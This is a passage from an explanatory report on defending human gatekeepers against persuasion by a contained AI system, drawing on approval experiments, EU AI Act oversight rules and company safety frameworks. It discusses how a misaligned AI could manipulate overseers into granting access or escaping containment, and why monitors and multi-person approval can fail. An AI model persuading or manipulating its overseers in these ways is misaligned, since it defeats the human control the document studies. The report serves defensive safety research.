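These low figures depend on the administrators being independent, and colleagues usually aren't. They have had the same training, have seen the same system work well for months, and may have the same manager waiting for an answer. Suppose 2% of messages would persuade everyone, while each person's overall chance of giving in stays at 5%. All three would then give in together about 2% of the time, 160 times as often as if they were independent.

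Repetition also matters. A system that makes 50 independent attempts on one person succeeds at least once with probability 92%.

| Who must approve | One attempt, independent people | One attempt, shared weakness | 50 attempts, independent people | 50 attempts, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 5% | 5% | 92% | 92% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 10.7% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
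| Both of two | 0.25% | 2.1% | 12% | 65% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 64% |

If the gatekeepers share a weakness, adding a third person lowers the risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%. A company would gain more by finding a second person who falls for different things than by adding a third who resembles the first two. The columns for 50 attempts treat each attempt as independent, but somebody who has refused ten times might become more suspicious or more tired.

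Each additional approver also increases the share of good requests that are refused. If three administrators each wrongly refuse 5% of good requests, independently of one another, then requiring all three to approve raises the share refused to 14.3%. The requirement also takes up three people's time, so it makes sense for a standing connection to another network but not for the forty routine requests that arrive in a day.

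### Whether two people are two safeguards

In an aviation study, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. If two people each missed 40% of problems independently, both would miss the same problem only 16% of the time. The errors of two people watching the same display evidently aren't independent, perhaps because each relies on the other as well as on the machine.

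Hospitals use a two-person rule every day, when a second nurse checks a drug before a patient gets it. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Double-checking also adds to nurses' workload and spreads responsibility, so each nurse may feel less responsible.

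One problem is that a signature doesn't prove that the signer checked anything. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, double-checking ranges from independent verification to a second nurse confirming what the first has just told them. Nurses skip or shorten it when they are busy or often interrupted, when no colleague is free, or when the risk seems low. When a trusted colleague writes "looks fine to me, can you approve?", an administrator is in the same position as a second nurse who has already been told the answer.

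Experiments on bribery are closer to containment than studies of dosing errors are, because they include a player who gains if the safeguard fails. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), one player could send money, which the experimenter tripled, to another player acting as an official. The official could then return the favour at a small cost. This gave the briber a profit but took more from other participants, or from a donation to Doctors without Borders, than the two of them gained. In some versions, two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal.

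With one official, 25% of possible deals went through. With two, 47% went through when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, the veto should have lowered the figure below 25%.

How the pairs reached agreement helps explain this. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and tried again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages, after which any remaining disagreement counted as a refusal. Schikora read the messages and concluded that they were mainly about profit, which crowded out concern for the people who would lose. Pairs also seem to have been better at working out that ten rounds of mutual favours paid more than a single betrayal. They were slightly less corruptible than individuals when bribes were small, but much more corruptible when bribes were large.

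The bribers also adapted, raising their average offer from about 3.2 units with a single official to 4.15 units when two officials had to share the money.

Other results are more mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Gatekeepers at an AI company don't usually get a share of a bribe, so Schikora's figures don't apply to them directly. But two engineers on a late project both benefit if a request is approved, and each can give the other reasons to approve it. The second person should therefore come from a team that gains nothing from approval. It would also help if both people wrote down their votes before talking, and if discussion could change an approval to a refusal but not the reverse. Either person could still raise an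 objection the other missed, which is the main benefit of discussion. The drawback is that one person's misunderstanding can block a good request until somebody submits a better one.

### The argument that persuasion is a poor way out

The calculation with 50 attempts assumes that a system can fail 49 times without consequences. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, think this is unrealistic. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), they ask how people could defend themselves against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They treat people as side channels, routes that bypass a security protocol without breaking it. They hypothesise that persuasion is never certain to work, and that a system relying on it has to accept that uncertainty and a real chance of detection.

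They also propose making this route harder with multi-party authorisation and shared secrets. A shared secret divides a key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can reconstruct it, but any two learn nothing about it. If each person independently has the invented 5% chance of giving in, at least three of the five would give in about 0.12% of the time. That is about nine times the figure for three people who must all agree, but work can continue when two of the five are away. A manager in a hurry also can't waive a split key, as they could a rule in a staff handbook.

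Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't promise perfect containment. They want defences that deny, delay and expose an attack, which gives people time to respond.

Detection may be the strongest part of their case. Suppose a system can keep trying to persuade the same administrator until it succeeds or the administrator reports it, and a report shuts it down. If the administrator reports half of the attempts they refuse, the system's overall chance of success is about 10%, however many times it tries. If they report one in ten, it is about 34%, and if they never report any, the system almost certainly succeeds eventually. A company could therefore gain a lot by making reports quick and welcome, even if its staff became no harder to persuade.

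Some evidence suggests that AI systems persuade less effectively when they hide their intent. Velez and colleagues, whose hidden chatbot barely moved political views, conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash from customers. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot also lost about half of its advantage when it concealed its sales pitch. But people can report only the persuasion they recognise, so an administrator who has just come to share the system's view would see nothing to report. Most of the people advised by Sabour and colleagues' hidden-goal assistants called them helpful.

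*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* casts doubt on whether a misaligned AI could reliably get its way by manipulating people, and suggests that other defences may deserve more effort. It still calls for research into which protections work, both in single conversations and over long relationships.

RAND's critics agree that putting several people in the AI's way is one of RAND's better ideas, but they doubt it can reduce the AI's chance of success as much as RAND hopes. Many of the other proposed safeguards also depend on people. Encryption fails if the keyholder hands over the key, and someone can carry a file to a computer that has no network connection. Human attackers got the Stuxnet worm onto isolated machines at an Iranian nuclear site.

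The critics also ask whether anyone could put enough careful people around every power station, weapon and water supply. Repeatedly reviewing all those defences could take years, and AI might advance faster than the reviews. A system that had already done great harm might frighten people into obeying it. This is the extreme case of a shared weakness, because the threat works on everyone in the chain at once.

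These objections are weaker for a laboratory with one contained system and a handful of gatekeepers. The laboratory doesn't have to protect the whole world's infrastructure, and a system that can't yet act outside its containment has less to threaten people with. But the objection about shared weakness still applies, and although the system might fail to persuade a gatekeeper, the laboratory can't rely on that.

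### Planning for a slightly better persuader

Some safety writers plan for a system somewhat more persuasive than the best humans, rather than an all-powerful persuader. They would run automated tests first, so that developers learn something about a new model before anyone talks to it. Only a small, screened team would then talk to it, and the team would have no power to change code or permissions. Members would work in pairs of people from different backgrounds, communicating with the model only by text at first, with time limits and compulsory breaks. A weaker model might reword messages in both directions to remove clues about the person and make the system's language somewhat less persuasive.

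This plan assumes that persuasion takes time, because breaks and time limits would do nothing if a sentence or two were enough. It also assumes that a team member who has come to believe the system will be less able to persuade colleagues than the system was. Lemoine's case fits the second assumption, since none of the colleagues he asked to look after LaMDA answered.

Testing the plan is difficult because nobody has a superhuman persuader to test it with. One suggestion is to train a strong language model to steer a weaker one, which would stand in for the human. However, the strong model might succeed by finding odd inputs that confuse the weaker model but would mean nothing to a person. Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations also give reason for caution, since the models in them heeded an adviser's warnings far more than people did.

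Several parts of the plan resemble measures that researchers have tested separately on ordinary people, with ordinary models.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest measure is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who was told that an AI was the author believed it.

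Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when a label attributed the arguments to an AI. Results may differ partly because studies measured different things, since people can give a labelled argument a lower rating and still move just as far towards its conclusion.

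Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation by having 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All participants used the same chatbot, and only the label they saw before and during the conversation differed.

| What the notice contained | Average rise in support, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
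| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no notice, at least 98% correctly said so afterwards. A gatekeeper always knows this too, so labelling would add nothing, even though it takes almost no effort.

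Stating the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect, much like the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested. People who knew the purpose argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also didn't try to escape the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Tomaino found that people argue less with a machine, so a notice that gets them to argue again may address the right problem.

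Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the order to hide its goal. A laboratory would lack this advantage, because a system under test might have an aim that nobody has discovered. The laboratory could give only a general warning, but in Orchinik and Rand's experiments a general warning worked about as well as a specific one.

The drawbacks of warnings are less clear than their benefits. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally; the estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100. But they did not test whether warned people also resist good arguments. If warned people do, warned administrators will refuse more of the requests that deserve approval, which are the large majority.

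Warnings may also lose force as people get used to them, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge about their own notice, and an engineer would see the same notice dozens of times a day. The chatbot in their study also had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not try to counter the warning. A contained system might infer the warning from the gatekeeper's first suspicious reply.

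### Training and experience

Training takes longer than reading a notice, but its effects might last longer. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research on automation found that training did not prevent automation bias. In the experiment by Skitka et al., however, training that dealt specifically with automation bias reduced errors of commission (following bad advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the automation did not flag).

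That difference makes sense, because it is much easier to teach people to compare a recommendation with the other information in front of them than to teach them to look where nothing prompts them to. At the billing company, such training might stop the engineer from approving a command that names the wrong server, but it probably wouldn't get them to open the fourth file in a repair when the system has flagged only three.

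*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes training people with examples of AI systems going wrong. The method comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He proposed that people who learn to answer a weak version of an argument will better resist the strong version. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains supported this and found that the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. In a field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about common manipulation methods.

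Most of this evidence comes from fixed messages, which can't adapt when somebody sees through them. Practice on realistic requests from the gatekeeper's own work seems more promising than videos or lists of tactics. However, it would take staff away from that work, and people who have just practised spotting bad requests may mistake legitimate ones for bad ones for a while.

If training has limits, a company might hope that years of experience protect a gatekeeper better. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

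| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Bad suggestions were far more common than they should be in a real product, which ought to have made the problem easier to notice. But the radiologists had no particular reason to think that anything was trying to mislead them, whereas a gatekeeper would. Each suggestion was also only a category on a scale, with no supporting argument and no reply to a doctor's doubts.

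Choosing gatekeepers by background doesn't look promising either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with human persuaders across 49 groups of participants, defined by 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of the groups. An organisation would do better to test candidates on realistic requests than to assume that some type of person is immune.

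### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots use procedures that interrupt quick judgements, such as checklists or a pause to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Researchers who study AI advice call these cognitive forcing functions. One requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes this as a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

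*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice significantly more than explanations did. The forcing functions most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the gatekeepers a company most needs to worry about.

Other experiments suggest that recording a decision before seeing the system's advice is not enough, though it does keep the system from shaping that first decision. Holbrook and Jones and their colleagues tested people who had all answered before they got the machine's advice, and many changed their answers anyway.

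If an administrator first refuses a request, then approves it after reading the AI system's case for it, the request could go automatically to a second person who has not read that case. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, but it would direct attention to approvals that may have resulted from persuasion. It would also record how often the system changes people's minds.

A gatekeeper could see only what the system wants to reach and for how long, and write down what access the job should need, before reading the system's reasons. For the billing software, an administrator who first wrote "one copy of last month's records" would at least notice that a standing connection gave more access than that.

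Gatekeepers who form their own judgement before seeing the system's can still benefit from its knowledge. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI gave its opinion either before or after doctors formed their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with the usual reference sources. The trial suggests that deciding first can involve little loss of accuracy, but because its AI was meant to help, it does not show that deciding first stops a hostile system.

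The main drawback of these safeguards is that they annoy people, and annoyed people find shortcuts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the procedures that best reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can worsen performance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that interrupts a suspicious conversation and can make the user write a response before continuing. The tool sets no minimum length and doesn't check the content, so a busy engineer could type a single letter and continue.

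### Shorter and slower messages

Limiting how much a system can write, and how fast, would remove part of what makes it persuasive. In the comparison with debaters, the limits held the AI to about 51 words per message, with a delay of about a minute and a half. This reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. The conversations had almost as many exchanges as without the limits, so the reduction didn't come from people quitting early.

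The AI had to persuade people within those limits, which makes this a tougher test than most of the others. It still did as well as coached champion debaters, so a slow, terse system is not harmless. Each attempt to change someone's view of a policy was also limited to one conversation, but a contained system might have months to make the same number of points.

A company can enforce these limits with ordinary software, whereas an instruction to be accurate works only if the system obeys it. But the limits would make the system much less useful. One proposal for highly persuasive systems would allow less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour of conversation. At 51 words a message, that is at most about 765 words in an hour of conversation, which is enough to discuss a network connection with an administrator but not to review a long program with an engineer.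 A company would probably have to restrict only the messages in which the system asks for something, and leave its ordinary work unrestricted.

Short messages also do little about deference, because some of Jones and colleagues' participants dropped correct answers after a bare statement with no reasons.

A longer delay might also help by giving a gatekeeper time to sleep and get a second opinion, which the AI-box games didn't allow. The debater experiment measured how much persuasion had faded after months, so it can't show how much would fade overnight. Delaying a standing connection that nobody needs today would do little harm, but a delay during an outage would do much more.

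### Keeping the people who talk away from the decision

The proposal for a small team that talks to a new model but controls nothing goes further than the other measures. A tester who came to love the system, or to believe everything it wrote, could not grant it any permissions, because that power would belong to someone who had never interacted with it. This separation should work equally well against sympathy, manipulation and honest but mistaken argument, because nobody has to recognise which of them has happened.

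The tester can still talk to the person who decides, like the engineer who argued the system's case over lunch. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an AI's persuasive effect remains when a person passes on its case. The debater experiment gives a rough idea, since ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and the AI by about 13. Much of the system's advantage may be lost if a convinced tester argues in their own words, but a tester who forwards its message gives the person who decides both the system's own argument and a colleague's endorsement.

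The proposals therefore also restrict the team. Managers would rescreen its members every few months and never transfer them to jobs involving the model's weights or the company's long-term direction. The model would keep no lasting memory of who they were. Members would work in pairs, with one approving the model's replies before the other saw them, and the two could not talk directly. These jobs would be rather lonely, and loneliness is one reason people see a mind in a machine.

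Separation also has a drawback for the company, because the person who decides can no longer question the system directly. If the system's request is ambiguous, any clarification has to go through the tester, and a sensible request may be rejected because the tester explained it badly. A small firm with one administrator cannot fully separate the roles of tester and decision-maker.

A partial version would still be practical at the billing company. The engineer could talk to the system but would have to submit the system's request for access on a form, explaining in their own words what access the job needs and what would happen without it. The administrator would see only the form, not the conversation. If the engineer couldn't fill it in without copying the system's text, that would be a good reason to delay the request.

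## How laws and safety frameworks treat the human overseer

Most companies can choose whether to use a second approver or a request form, but European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. The largest AI developers have also published frameworks listing the dangers they test for. Both the law and the frameworks rely on people, but they cover whether an overseer can stop a system in much more depth than whether the overseer will do so when it matters.

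### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

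- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An engineer may have a stop button and full authority to refuse a command, yet approve it without reading it. In Article 14 of the EU AI Act, only the item on automation bias deals with this problem. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, but the article does not require anyone to measure that tendency or show that they have reduced it. Awareness is probably weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias.

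*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more. Article 14 of the Act names automation bias, so the essay overstates its criticism that the article doesn't acknowledge such problems. But Article 14 only requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, and makes no special provision for overseers who relax because a system is nearly always right.

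The article is vague partly because it covers everything from exam marking to power grids. The EU's standards committee is still working on the details. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that the manual has a paragraph on automation bias. An experiment in which assessors plant errors in the system's output and count how many the overseers catch would be far more informative.

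Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as medical devices. A duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Even then, Article 14 will cover little of what this kind of containment involves. It doesn't mention persuasion or sympathy for a system. It addresses risks from a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a system with an aim of its own doesn't fit easily under either. It does require that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is when a laboratory most needs containment. The billing company's software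 would probably not count as high-risk.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

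Requiring two people to verify a match separately is valuable because people easily repeat each other's mistakes. But the Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. Both may also start by looking at the system's proposed match, so their errors may not be independent.

Article 14 requires a second person only for biometric identification. The notes justify this requirement by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person identified, but a wrong approval that exposed a whole network could be at least as serious. The rule also addresses an easier problem than a gatekeeper faces, because a face-matching system doesn't answer objections.

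### Manipulation in the code of practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, which they can meet by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and assess it again.

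The code's description of harmful manipulation includes influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions. A release committee or an administrator who controls access to a model could belong to the second group. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise. A company could therefore include a scenario in which a model persuades its own overseer, but it could also limit its scenarios to elections and fraud.

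The AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that the Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure attempts, because manipulation undermines a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. Measuring attempts also matters for containment, because even a failed attempt to manipulate a gatekeeper is grounds for stopping the system.

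### How Google DeepMind tests for it

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a separate threshold for harmful manipulation. This is one of its critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

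Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative methods it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared the groups on how far their opinions moved and how willing they were to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative methods more often than the previous model but did not have significantly more influence, and the company concluded that it was well below the threshold.

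Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then ran a much larger version with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal in both AI conditions. In one, they explicitly told it to manipulate people, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone.

| Subject | What participants could spend a bonus on | Effect of the AI compared with cards |
|---|---|---|
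| Public policy | A donation to a campaign group | Both versions changed opinions more and got more people to sign petitions, but not to donate |
| Finance | An investment | Both versions changed preferences more and got more people to invest |
| Health | A trial of a food supplement | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did |

When the researchers told the model to manipulate participants, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. The instruction made no significant difference to the model's effect on participants' policy views or actions. More generally, the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict success, so a monitor that looked for them in messages to a gatekeeper could miss much effective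 persuasion.

The results also differed between subjects, and between India and the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a system for manipulation in the settings where people will use it. By that reasoning, a test in which members of the public choose a supplement can't show whether an engineer would approve a network connection.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves a further gap because it classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses a model to influence other people. If a model reached the manipulation level, the framework would require protections against misuse before the company released it to the public, but not before its own staff used it. The company would still have to secure the model against theft. The framework's misalignment rules, which concern models with bad aims, do cover high-risk internal use, but their thresholds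 depend on abilities other than manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also puts manipulation under misuse and covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories of risk. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o, which users later campaigned to keep, as a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories.

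The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the list of capabilities the company tracks. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would track a capability only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It planned to deal with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations.

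This position is reasonable for mass persuasion, which takes time and which other people can notice and answer. It is much less convincing for containment, because a gatekeeper can approve a request in a second and nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has copied them.

OpenAI has since introduced safety reviews before internal and external deployment, but these cover persuasion only if the reviewers treat it as a risk. The code of practice creates a firmer obligation to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI signed it a few months after dropping persuasion from the categories tracked by its own framework.

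In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which also signed the code, acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

A company's framework is a poor guide to how its models behave. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even though its developer, Google DeepMind, was the only one of the three companies whose framework had a level dedicated to manipulation. But the experiment measured obedience to a user, so it doesn't show which model is most likely to manipulate a gatekeeper for its own purposes.

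### Testing the company's own staff

None of these three companies appears to have published a test of whether a model can persuade the company's own gatekeepers.

Google DeepMind's work on misalignment covers a closely related threat. Its Gemini 3 Pro report lists decision sabotage, in which a model undermines decisions that people make with its help, as one of three main ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. But the company assesses this threat by testing whether a model can understand its own situation and avoid detection. In one task, the model works as a customer-support agent and has to break rules without an automated checker catching it. A model could fail that task and still be good at persuading employees.

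In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested a version of decision sabotage on people. They asked participants to make a fictional business decision with help from a model that was secretly steering them towards the wrong choice. Versions of the model that pushed harder misled more people but also aroused more suspicion. The researchers said they were worried about models influencing decisions on their own deployment, but the participants were not making such decisions, and the models tested are now old.

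Google DeepMind's framework treats employees as a risk mainly because they might misuse or steal a model. Background checks and limits on access suit that problem. They offer less protection against an honest employee whom a model has persuaded, because that person would pass the background check and may need the access for their job.

Testing staff would give imprecise results because few people are gatekeepers. If a company tested 20 of them once each and half gave in, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Repeated tests would help, but staff might learn to recognise them. Even a rough result for staff would be more relevant than a precise one for the general public.

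### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and often defer to it or override it at the wrong times.

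Green's second objection follows from the first. Officials who believe that a person will catch a system's errors may approve a flawed system that they would otherwise have rejected. The agency and the software's supplier can then blame the overseer for failures that he or she had little chance of preventing.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that an imperfect safeguard can still be useful. In the earlier billing example, a reviewer who caught 30% of 50 bad requests stopped 15 of them. Naming an overseer also gives somebody the authority to halt the system and makes clear who must answer for a decision. Otherwise, everyone involved could blame the software.

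Which side is right depends largely on what the company would do without the reviewer. If it would run the billing system anyway, the reviewer prevents 15 bad approvals. If it allows the system to make these requests only because a reviewer is there, the same reviewer, performing equally well, lets through 35 bad requests that the system would not otherwise have made.

It is fair to hold an administrator responsible for a bad approval if they had the time, information and authority to refuse. But if they had forty requests to read that day and a manager demanding quick answers, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever arranged the work, and blaming the administrator would do little to prevent the next mistake.

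Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He also proposes that the public be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

The demand for evidence would suit containment well, because a developer could test its gatekeepers before giving a model access that depends on them. Public review would be harder, because publishing exactly how gatekeepers fail could help an attacker or the model itself. The developer could instead show the full results to a regulator or an outside auditor and publish only a summary.
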